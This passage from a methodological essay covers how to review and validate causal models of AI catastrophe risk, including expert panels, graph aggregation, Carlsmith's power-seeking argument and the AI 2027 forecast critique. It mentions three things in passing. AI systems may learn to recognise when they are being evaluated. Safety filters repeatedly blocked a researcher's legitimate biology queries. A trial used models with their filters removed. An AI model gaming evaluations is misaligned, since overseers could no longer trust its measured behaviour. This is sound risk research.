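Using the same people to build and test a model is an example of what psychologists call criterion contamination. The most direct remedy is to split the experts into two groups before the work starts, one to build the graph and the other only to review it. If there are too few experts for that, Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest giving different parts of the network to different experts, or asking experts whether the model would apply outside their own field.

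They also suggest asking experts to assess their answers from a rival's perspective. For Carlsmith's argument, an expert might ask which premise Soares would attack first. An author who asked this in advance might have anticipated Soares's objection to separating trillion-dollar damage from full disempowerment.

Another test is known in simulation research as a Turing test. The modeller prepares several altered versions of the graph, perhaps with one arrow reversed or one node missing, and asks experts to pick out the original. If eight reviewers each saw five versions, including the original, and were only guessing, four or more would choose the original about 6% of the time, and five or more about 1% of the time.

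Passing this test shows that other experts share the modeller's view of the problem, but that view could still be wrong. A failure may be more useful, because if most reviewers prefer the same altered version, the modeller knows which arrow to reconsider. The test works only with reviewers who have never seen the graph, which rules out most AI risk specialists for an argument as well known as Carlsmith's.

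### A review in six steps

A modeller can combine these remedies with methods from other fields:

1. Recruit reviewers who had no part in the model. Give them a written definition of the outcome, including a date, and a short practice problem.
2. Ask each reviewer to draw a graph alone, before seeing the draft, and to list the factors they considered but left out, with reasons.
3. Match up the nodes that mean the same thing, then show everyone the draft and the modeller's own list of omissions.
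4. Ask reviewers to rate every possible arrow, including those missing from the draft, and to explain their ratings.
5. Have a facilitator circulate the ratings and reasons without names, and let the reviewers revise their answers.
6. Publish the final graph with a record of the remaining disagreements.

The independent graphs in the second step are the best chance of finding a missing node, because a reviewer who starts from the draft will probably comment on its five nodes and may never think of a sixth.

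Without a list of omitted factors, a reviewer can't tell whether the modeller rejected a factor or never thought of it. *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users* (Perkins, Tai and Marsh) proposes recording the relevant factors that a network excludes, along with the knowledge that supports or conflicts with the network. The aim is to let experts criticise and change a model without deep technical knowledge.

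Rating every possible arrow takes a lot of work, because n nodes have n(n − 1) possible arrows. Five nodes have 20, and twenty nodes have 380. The modeller can reduce the number by sorting the nodes into time periods, or tiers, and ruling out arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. To check the missing arrows, reviewers can answer independence questions like those for the five-node graph, which is easier than judging a blank space in a diagram.

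A useful record of dissent includes the reasons as well as the votes. For example, five of eight reviewers might want an arrow from safety effort to harm because safety teams also monitor systems after release, while the other three want a separate node for monitoring. Another modeller could turn that dispute into a structural switch and test whether it changes the model's results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported similarly proposed tracking each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. They generally agreed that modellers should update a model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only at fixed dates.

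### Evidence for anonymous rounds

The fifth step is a version of the Delphi method, which began in the early 1950s with a study of expert opinion at the RAND Corporation. Participants first answer alone. A facilitator then shows them one another's answers and reasons, without names, and they can revise their own answers in another round. The aim is to share knowledge while limiting the influence of senior or forceful people. Most changes happen in the second round, and few studies go beyond three.

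*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system that applies this method to building Bayesian networks. Participants work through six steps, from understanding the problem to writing a report, with separate steps for choosing variables, drawing arrows and entering probabilities. At each step they must share a first attempt before they can see anyone else's. They keep the same pseudonym throughout and can send private messages to the facilitator but not to each other. The facilitator then assembles a group solution, or the group adopts the individual solution that its members rated highest.

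Unlike traditional Delphi, the system lets people move on at their own pace and read each other's work directly. Nicholson and colleagues made this change because a full set of rounds for each of six steps took far too long. They accept that it may bring back some of the biases Delphi is meant to prevent.

In the first of two reported trials, 29 people used the system on their own to solve three probability problems, each containing a tempting fallacy, and 30 others used ordinary office software after general training in reasoning. Raters who did not know which method each person had used scored the system's users substantially higher. In the second trial, groups of up to eight using the system scored significantly higher on all three problems than individuals using the best available pen-and-paper methods.

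The second trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the system, because groups may do better than individuals with any tool. The researchers acknowledge this and say they couldn't afford a third condition. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 198 people who started in groups, 145 (73%) took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 individuals (52%). Both trials scored written reports, so they provide only indirect evidence about the graphs.

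In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues tested whether rating and revision lead to better graphs. People with a little training drew graphs for two problems, then received six other graphs for each problem, rated them on a seven-point scale and revised their own if they wished. Both the top-rated graphs and the revised ones were significantly better on average than the first attempts. Choosing the top-rated graphs worked better than revision and seemed quicker, but it can't produce a graph that nobody has drawn, so the researchers recommend using both.

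The graphs could be scored because each problem had a standard answer, but nobody has such an answer for AI risk. If all the reviewers share a mistaken theory, they may give the highest rating to the graph that expresses it most clearly.

A trial on tuberculosis is closer to real risk modelling. In *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment* (2016), Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues asked eight health experts which of eight variables influenced one another. The aim was to help decide how Australia should test migrants for the disease. Sorting the variables into four tiers reduced the possible questions from 56 to 34. The experts practised on a story about wet grass, rain and a sprinkler, then answered the real questions in two rounds.

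Several experts commented that blood tests are less reliable for the young and the old. After reading this, one expert who had rejected an arrow from age to test result changed their answer, and another became less confident. The modellers had not expected that arrow. As a group, the experts also avoided the common mistake of drawing an arrow from the test result to the disease, which people make because doctors reason in that direction.

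The same researchers had almost finished a tuberculosis model by interviewing experts in the usual way. After they reduced it to the same eight variables, the two graphs differed by eight arrows, although they averaged only 12 arrows each. Some differences arose because the models had different purposes. Even so, two careful procedures produced quite different graphs of a well-studied disease, so one round of reviews shouldn't give much confidence in every arrow of an AI risk model.

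The trial also shows a limit of rating arrows between fixed nodes. The modellers had chosen the eight variables with the help of one expert, and they asked the other experts only about the connections. The experts drew an arrow from a migrant's region of origin to having a relative with tuberculosis. This arrow stands in for common causes that weren't among the variables, such as families living close together. It is adequate for predicting who has the disease, but in a model of policy, an arrow like this could suggest an intervention that wouldn't work.

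### Combining several experts' graphs

The researchers combined the tuberculosis experts' answers using a counting method they credit to Peter Serwylo, whose doctoral thesis covers building networks from many experts' conflicting opinions. Each yes for an arrow counts as +1 and each no as −1. The researchers kept arrows with a total of at least +3, which excluded the controversial ones without requiring everyone to agree.

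Voting on each arrow separately can produce a graph with a loop, even if no expert drew one. Suppose three experts each draw a chain linking competitive pressure, early deployment and investment in AI.

| Arrow | Expert 1: A → B → C | Expert 2: B → C → A | Expert 3: C → A → B | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| B → C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| C → A | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |

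A majority of the experts supports each arrow, so the combined graph runs from A to B to C and back to A. Because of this cycle, it can't be a Bayesian network.

A higher threshold for including an arrow prevents loops in the combined graph. Each expert's graph has no loops, so it can include at most two arrows of a three-arrow loop. The three arrows therefore can't all have the support of more than two thirds of the experts. For a loop of k arrows, the limit is (k − 1)/k, so longer loops need a higher threshold.

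Tiers also help prevent loops, because a loop can't run through two tiers if arrows never go back in time. In the tuberculosis trial, no tier had more than three variables. If all eight experts answer yes or no, an arrow needs at least six yes votes (75%) to reach a total of +3 or more. The tiers and this threshold together therefore made a loop impossible, as long as each expert's own answers contained no loop.

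In the AI example, the loop may be real. High pressure can lead to early deployment, which attracts investment, which increases the pressure again. All three experts would then be right about the arrows they drew. Deleting the least popular arrow would remove this feedback from the model. Giving each node a date would keep it, with pressure in 2027 affecting deployment in 2028, which affects investment in 2029, which affects pressure in 2030.

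A strict threshold has a drawback, because leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including it. In the tuberculosis trial, the vote rejected the arrow from the decision to do a blood test to the test's result. Several experts reasoned that taking a test doesn't change what it finds, but they seem to have missed that "no result" was one of the possible results. Others pointed out that a result requires a test, but they were outvoted, and the modellers put the arrow back by hand. If a disputed arrow runs forwards in time, it may be safer to keep it and use the probabilities to represent its effect as small.

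Voting can also create a causal path that no expert believes in. Suppose a chain of three arrows leads from competition to catastrophe, and each of three experts rejects a different arrow. Each arrow still gets two votes out of three, so the whole chain appears in the combined graph.

Adopting the highest-rated individual graph, as BARD allows, avoids both problems but loses anything that only the other experts noticed. If the experts' graphs represent different theories of how a catastrophe would happen, the modeller should probably keep them separate and compare their results.

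### How AI risk maps have been reviewed

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* based its map on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts, and extended an existing diagram. This is a sensible way to collect hypotheses. By Pitchforth and Mengersen's standard, though, the experts who contributed to the map can't also review it independently, and anyone who started from the earlier diagram may have inherited its omissions.

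*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the project's quantitative successor, a 2023 interactive model of Carlsmith's argument. Visitors can browse the diagram, enter their own probabilities and weight Carlsmith's argument against broader ones, such as the argument that humanity could lose its position as the most powerful species. This makes the structure much easier for outsiders to inspect, but the sliders change only probabilities and weights.

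The model also includes estimates from the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. These reviewers come closest to a separate review panel, since they judged someone else's argument. But they were asked to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, so those who doubted the premises themselves could only leave blanks. If the reviewers had first drawn their own graphs, the modellers would have had other structures to run.

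A reviewer comparing the team's description with its software would also find that the description lists seven conditions for catastrophe, while the software takes six probabilities. One of the seven, that developers build and deploy misaligned systems, has no premise of its own in Carlsmith's argument. Whoever enters the probabilities has to decide which of the six should cover it.

The team's main example of a successful model comes from a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off California. After years of deadlock, a shared model led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on a plan. That is good evidence that a model can help people negotiate, but the participants' agreement can't show whether the model's arrows were right.

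### Graphs drafted by language models

Drawing a graph of a long argument can take weeks, so researchers have begun to use language models for it. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), describes AMTAIR, a system in which a language model first converts a text into a hierarchy of causal claims, then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. Meyer used it to extract a network from Carlsmith's report and says it reduced weeks of work to minutes, but describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

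Even a perfect extraction would show only what Carlsmith argued, so it would miss any route to catastrophe he left out. The system is therefore more useful for comparing several authors' arguments than for checking any one of them.

In *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, Marx (2026) tried to build a graph of biological risks from a single policy report during a weekend programming event. A language model wrote dozens of short causal chains from the report, each leading from a source of risk through one to five intermediate events to a harm. The next task was to join the chains wherever two nodes meant the same thing, such as "bioweapon created" and "bioweapon built".

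The program took the most similar pair of labels, asked a language model to propose a common label, and then asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well the two nodes matched. It merged them if the score was at least 8 and the merger would not create a loop. Checking each merger for loops is another way to keep a combined graph free of them, but the result can depend on the order of the mergers, because an early one may block a later one.

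Marx tested the scoring on 50 pairs that should be merged and 50 that should not. The program accepted 74% of the first group and 16% of the second. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 candidate pairs are true matches. At these rates, the program would make 74 correct merges and 144 wrong ones, so about two thirds of its merges would be mistakes. Starting with the most similar pairs should lower that share, at least early in the process.

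Wrongly merging two nodes can damage the model more than a clumsy label does. If "loss of control" means a brief outage in one chain and permanent disempowerment in another, merging the two nodes creates a path from every cause of outages to permanent disempowerment.

These tests measure only whether the program recognises matching nodes. Marx did not compare the finished graph with one drawn by human experts. Marx is also not an expert on biological risks, and so could not judge the quality of the original chains. The same language model proposed the mergers and scored them, which may have biased the scores in favour of its own proposals. Its safety filters also repeatedly blocked requests about biology, so the graph might underrepresent the risks those requests were about. Marx presents the work as a proof of concept and advises against basing decisions on its results.

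No one has yet properly measured how closely machine-drafted graphs of AI risk match human ones. For now, a modeller could treat such a graph as one more independent draft in the second step of a review. Human reviewers should finish their own graphs before they see it, for the same reason they shouldn't see the modeller's draft. Giving language models votes on the final arrows is riskier. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems supply judgements about the risks of similar systems, particularly if more capable systems learn to recognise when people are evaluating them.

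### Separate builders and auditors

The workshop participants also concluded that an organisation that provides services to the developers of an AI risk model should not later audit that model. The workshop report suggests drawing on independent verification and validation, a practice from other industries in which a body with no stake in a system checks it.

Some participants thought that AI companies should have to produce at least the basic risk models for their own systems. Outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend these models using their own information. This division of work matters most when a regulator uses a model to set a risk threshold, because the company then has an interest in a structure that gives a low estimate. The report lists random assignment of evaluators as a research topic, because an evaluator chosen by the company may hope to be chosen again.

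Auditors may not need access to everything. Participants suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They would still share the most detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, because a precise graph of an attack could help an attacker. Within those limits, a company could let an auditor review its nodes and arrows before disclosing any probabilities. The auditor should draw its own graph first, because even an outside auditor can miss what the company left out if it starts from the company's graph.

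## What experts notice and miss when they review a model

Reviewers who start from someone else's diagram tend to overlook what it leaves out. The classic evidence is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The experiment used one for a car that won't start, and its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

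One group of students saw the whole tree and divided 100 imagined cases of a car failing to start among its branches. On average, they put 7.8 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those branches. If the second group had fully allowed for the gaps, they would have put 46.8 cases under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 there. They had accounted for only about 6 of the 39 missing cases and assigned the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 cases to 43.

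Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they still raised the last category only about half as much as they should have, even though they obviously knew that cars have ignition systems. A reviewer can therefore know about a cause and still not think of it while looking at a diagram that omits it.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, the remaining branches may be vague enough to absorb them, or people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Each explanation calls for a different remedy in a review panel. Prompts would help reviewers think of missing causes, and clear definitions would make the branches less vague. Reviewers who trust the modeller too much need to be told that the draft is incomplete.

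Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than those who knew less, but they also didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

In a model of AI risk, forgetting a route to catastrophe may make the world look safer, because the probabilities of the different routes don't have to add up to a fixed total. The students' answers had to add up to 100, so the missing cases made the visible causes look more important instead. Suppose the true risk is 10%, with 6 percentage points from routes in the graph and 4 from routes it omits. Reviewers who accounted for as small a share of the missing risk as the students did would put the total at about 6.6%. Reviewers who did as well as the mechanics would put it at 8%.

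### Splitting a cause makes it seem more likely

In the same experiments, a branch seemed more important when the tree presented it as two branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built support theory around such effects. They wrote that how likely people think an event is depends on "the explicitness of its description" (quoted in *The importance of probability interference in social science*, 2007).

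The theory assigns each description a level of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 8, the judged probability of a catastrophe is 0.20. Suppose a modeller then replaces the first description with "a catastrophe from misaligned systems or from deliberate misuse". Each part brings to mind reasons people had not considered, so each might have a support of 1.5. Their total support is then 3, and the judged probability rises to 0.27, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

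The gap between the sum of the parts and the whole grows as the number of parts increases, according to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method and to Suggest Corrections* (2013). One explanation needs no special theory of descriptions. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the pattern to random errors in memory. Suppose a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and misclassifies each one with probability d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

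(1 − 2d) × p + d

With d = 0.05, an event with a true probability of 0.20 gets an average estimate of 0.23. If the modeller splits it into four parts, 0.05 is added to each part, and the estimates add up to 0.38. The same formula predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 1 on average, which matches experimental results.

This bias works in the opposite direction from the multiple stage fallacy, because dividing catastrophe into many alternative routes may make it look too likely. When reviewers name a missing route and their total estimate rises, the route may well belong in the graph, but part of the increase may come from listing it separately.

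Splitting a category can also lower its estimated probability. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged death from disease to be less likely when the question split it into pneumonia and a remainder of diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases. Pneumonia is an unlikely cause of death, and starting with it seems to have made more likely causes harder to think of. Support theory does not allow for this result. A modeller who wants reviewers to consider "other routes to catastrophe" should avoid far-fetched examples, which could lead them to dismiss the whole category.

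### Graphs from different groups

Another reviewer may notice what one overlooks. How much adding reviewers helps depends on how different they are from one another.

For *Wisdom of stakeholder crowds in complex social–ecological systems* (2020), Aminpour and colleagues collected diagrams of how a fishery works from people who use or manage it, averaged them, and compared the result with the best scientific understanding. The average from a varied crowd came close to that understanding and did better than averages from more uniform groups. Adding more people could make a simple average worse, but this problem disappeared when the researchers averaged the diagrams within each type of participant first and then across types.

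The order of averaging matters most for an arrow that only a few people know about. Suppose a panel has 40 alignment researchers and 4 security specialists, and all the security specialists but none of the researchers draw an arrow from stolen AI models to misuse. The arrow has 9% support in a simple average and 50% if each profession is weighted equally. A modeller who used the simple average would probably drop it.

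Nobody can repeat the fishery test for AI catastrophe, but its result is still a good reason to recruit reviewers from several fields and to keep their answers separate at first.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Few AI risk models have had as much formal review as Carlsmith's. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve public reviews of his draft and forecasts from 21 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The public reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to 77% (Soares).

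Even a typical estimate is hard to identify. The median reviewer's figures implied a risk of 9.15%, but when *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fitted a curve to the spread of answers on each premise and multiplied them, half of the resulting distribution lay below 1%. This is a reason to look at the individual answers when using the reviews as evidence.

At least four of the twelve reviewers objected to part of the structure. Soares thought that survival, not catastrophe, was the outcome that required many conditions to hold. Another reviewer similarly objected that the report is about whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe by a certain date, not whether it will reach a state in which one is very unlikely. Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that multiplying the probabilities of six premises had made their own estimates too low.

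Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted a couple of percent, about five times as much. That gap would arise if each of his six answers were only about a quarter too low. He thought the structure might have biased him downwards even if the argument does require all six premises. Kokotajlo also said that his actual view was more pessimistic than the product of his answers.

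Both men found the problem by comparing the product with a direct judgement of the total. An extra question in the superforecasters' survey asked whether multiplying their answers gave a significantly different figure from estimating the probability directly, and in which direction. This comparison is a quick way to find out that something is wrong, but it can't show whether the product or the direct judgement is closer to the truth.

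Garfinkel also found a badly defined node. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan, and Garfinkel doubted that he and Carlsmith meant the same thing by planning. His example was the Go-playing program AlphaGo. One version searches through possible future moves, so it can improve a decision by searching for longer. Without the search, the program plays whatever move its neural network suggests. Garfinkel would say that only the first version plans. Kokotajlo replied that a large enough network might simulate future moves internally. Reviewers who disagree about what counts as planning are answering the same question with probabilities for different events.

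All these objections concern stated parts of the argument. A reader of the reviews explained why missing conditions attract less attention. Leaving a necessary condition out of a chain changes the final probability in the same way as giving that condition a probability of 100%. People rarely object to the omission, even though they would hesitate to give 100% to a written condition.

### The disputed curve in the AI 2027 forecast

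Nobody can yet say which objections to Carlsmith's argument were right. The dispute over *AI 2027* is more informative because its accompanying model was a computer program, so critics could run it and find definite mistakes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025 with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The group defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

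Two months later a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The main target was a curve for the time horizon of AI systems. If a system has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling at regular intervals. The forecast started from 15 minutes, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and it gave substantial weight to two different continuations:

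- **Exponential growth.** Every later doubling also takes 4.5 months.
- **Superexponential growth.** Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

On the superexponential curve, the time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The model's authors disagreed about what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland put it at ten years. The next table shows when each curve reaches these levels, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

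| Time horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The choice of curve matters more when the requirement is higher. It brings the date forward by 16 months for the lower requirement and by three years for the higher one. These figures leave out another part of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research and brings all the dates closer.

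The 45 months do not depend on the starting time horizon. As titotal observed, a system that starts with a time horizon of one nanosecond would also reach infinity within those 45 months. A Reddit user had already changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the program still gave 2026 as the most likely arrival year for a superhuman coder.

titotal fitted the superexponential curve and an alternative, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. The two fitted about equally well, so the data could not show which was right. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. A larger set of six curves, each with some argument for it, gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

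### What the authors defended

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, kept the superexponential curve and said the curve should have had more than its original weight of 45%. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such a system is ever built, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then.

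The group also argues that longer tasks depend more on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Because the same skills apply to many long tasks, going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted this for current AI systems, which learn from examples, because far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones. titotal also asked what could raise the time horizon from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, as the curve implies, when neither computing power nor data would change much.

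The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by a time horizon, as happened with planning in Carlsmith's argument. The AI Futures Project measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an infinite horizon only requires a system to match people at tasks of any length. Someone who thinks of the horizon as a measure of difficulty will find an infinite one absurd, because some tasks will always be too hard.

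The group also answered the nanosecond objection. If the starting horizon is lower, the first doubling should take longer, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. For example, a horizon one sixteenth as long is four doublings further back. The first doubling would then take about 6.9 months instead of 4.5, and the curve would reach infinity after 69 months instead of 45. This repair is reasonable, but it links two of the model's inputs that the original program did not link.

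The 10% shrinking factor remains a weak point. Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others before working out what shrinking factor his estimates implied. Comparing tasks that last hours with tasks that last weeks implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doublings reach infinity after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and matched his intuitions better.

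### What the authors changed

The critique was better at exposing errors in the program. The next table lists some of them and how they were found.

| Fault | How someone found it | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| The program implied that AI tools had slowed research down in earlier years | titotal ran the model backwards in time | Corrected the formula |
| An argument for the superexponential curve pointed the other way | titotal worked through an example | Removed the argument |
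| The simulation did not use the curve fitted to a benchmark, only forecasts informed by it | titotal compared the description with the code | Clarified the description |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | titotal compared it with the model's output | Published a revised graph |
| The model ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods | The authors noticed it in 2026 | Added training runs to the model |

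The error in the first row was a small coding mistake. The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor that rises from about 1.1 today to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part of each number above 1, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1 = 1.87. Correcting this made the median arrival date nine months later. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it would have caught the mistake if it had run the model backwards before publishing.

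All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These figures are for the time horizon model with Lifland's inputs. Some newspapers reported a different change, and the group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that they had compared its old most likely year with its new medians.

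The authors say that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, but the coding error and the misleading graph remained. The curve was easier to notice. *The practical value of flawed models* is an essay by someone who had also explored the code and had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Even so, its author did not discover how strangely the curve behaved and missed several of the other faults.

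The omission of training time took even longer to correct. In a follow-up comment, titotal nearly identified it by asking whether AI systems would no longer need retraining. The forecasters added training time about a year later, which made very fast progress after the automation of coding less likely in the model. In the critique, titotal also named several other factors the model left out, including the supply of data, regulation and total investment, but did not work out what difference any of them would make. Lifland still lists data as something the model does not represent separately, and adjusts his own forecast by judgement instead. A critic who finds a faulty equation can often correct it, but adding a missing node requires designing a new part of the model and estimating its inputs.

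A later version of the model has a new structure that depends less on the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth, which could lead to vastly different predictions, and that nobody knew what time horizon corresponded to full automation of coding. The new version combines three methods. One still uses time horizons, another uses the revenue of AI companies, and the third, which has the most weight, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

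A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift needed for automated coding at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

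The forecasts have moved both in the direction the critics wanted and against it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later date after a correction is evidence that the correction mattered, but not that the new date is accurate.

### Designing a review to find omissions

The cases suggest reviewers are fairly good at questioning an arrow, premise or formula they can see. They are less reliable at finding a missing node, and they seldom find a coding error by reading. A modeller can therefore give people separate tasks instead of asking everyone for general comments. One person could run the program backwards and with extreme inputs, and another could compare the description with the code. Neither task requires a view about AI risk. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500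 each for their corrections, which is very little for changes of this size.

Other reviewers could spend all their time listing what the graph leaves out. To test how well they do this, the modeller can remove a node known to matter from the draft, as the psychologists did with branches of the fault tree. Suppose three out of ten reviewers notice. If a real omission is equally easy to spot and the reviewers work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With only three reviewers, it is 34%. The modeller should warn the panel that something may have been removed, which is fairer and discourages reviewers from assuming the draft is complete.

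Two reviewers' independent lists of missing factors can also give a rough idea of how many are still unlisted. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer lists 12 missing factors, another lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the reviewers have found 18, so about 12 remain.

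This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to think of the same things, because their lists will overlap more. If the two lists had shared 8 factors, the estimated total would be only 15, and the modeller would conclude that only one was left to find. A language model could produce extra lists cheaply, but repeated answers from one model would overlap heavily and make the graph look nearly complete. The modeller would learn more from a second list by someone in another profession, preferably one who has not read much about AI risk.

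## Checking parts of the model against experiments and events

A modeller can test some parts of a model of AI catastrophe before a catastrophe happens. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and consider it underexplored for AI risk. In a simple graph of AI-assisted biological attacks, more capable AI models help novices do laboratory work. This raises the chance that somebody produces a dangerous virus, which raises the chance of a large outbreak. The next table shows how far researchers can observe each node.

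| Node | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|
| AI models' knowledge of biology | Scores on benchmarks |
| Novices' success in the laboratory | The results of trials with safe substitutes for dangerous viruses |
| Somebody produces a dangerous virus | Attempts that the authorities discover, but not the others |
| A large outbreak | Nothing, until it happens |

The first node, capability, is the easiest to observe and the furthest from the harm. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output, so a modeller who has checked only that node has learned little about the risk.

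Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing an experiment's results with the model's estimates before putting those results into the model. Once the results are in the model, its estimates will match the experiment even if its structure is wrong.

When results don't match the model's predictions, the pattern of mismatches can help show whether a parameter or an arrow is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without AI and 20% with it. Researchers then run a large trial in which they randomly assign which novices may use AI.

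| Success without AI | Success with AI | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | The baseline probability is too high, but AI doubles it as predicted |
| 10% | 13% | The arrow belongs in the graph, but its effect is weaker than predicted |
| 10% | 10% | The arrow may not belong in the graph, at least for these AI models and this task |
| 10% | 20%, with all the gains among people who had some laboratory experience | The graph needs a node for experience |

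Only the last two results are evidence against the structure. The third is strong evidence only if the trial was large enough to detect a modest effect.

### Setting inputs to zero or one

The extreme-conditions test that Pitchforth and Mengersen describe needs no data, because we often know what the output must be when an input is set to zero or one. The next table applies the test to some of the models described earlier and to one simple rule for the effect of AI help.

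| Model | Extreme input | What the output should be | What the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, and a successful attack costs $2 million | Every attack succeeds | $1 billion a year | $1 billion a year |
| A race between catastrophe and alignment | Researchers have no chance of solving alignment | Catastrophe always comes first | Catastrophe always comes first |
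| Carlsmith's product, read as the total risk | There are no strong incentives to build APS systems | Lower, but above zero | Zero |
| AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success by five | Novices always succeed without AI | 1 | 5 |

Carlsmith's product fails only if someone reads it as the total risk and not as a lower bound.

The fault in the last row is easy to miss at low probabilities, where multiplying a probability by five gives sensible answers. Multiplying the odds by five instead avoids the fault. A baseline of 30% then rises to 68%, and a baseline of 100% stays at 100%.

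A model can pass extreme-conditions tests and still be wrong between the extremes. If two steps each have probability p, both happen with probability p² if they are independent and p if they always occur together. Both formulas give 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, but at p = 0.4 they give 0.16 and 0.40. Extreme-conditions tests can therefore miss a shared cause, though they are good at finding faulty formulas, such as the AI 2027 curve that barely changed when given a starting value of 15 nanoseconds.

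### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the arrow from AI help to novices' success in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

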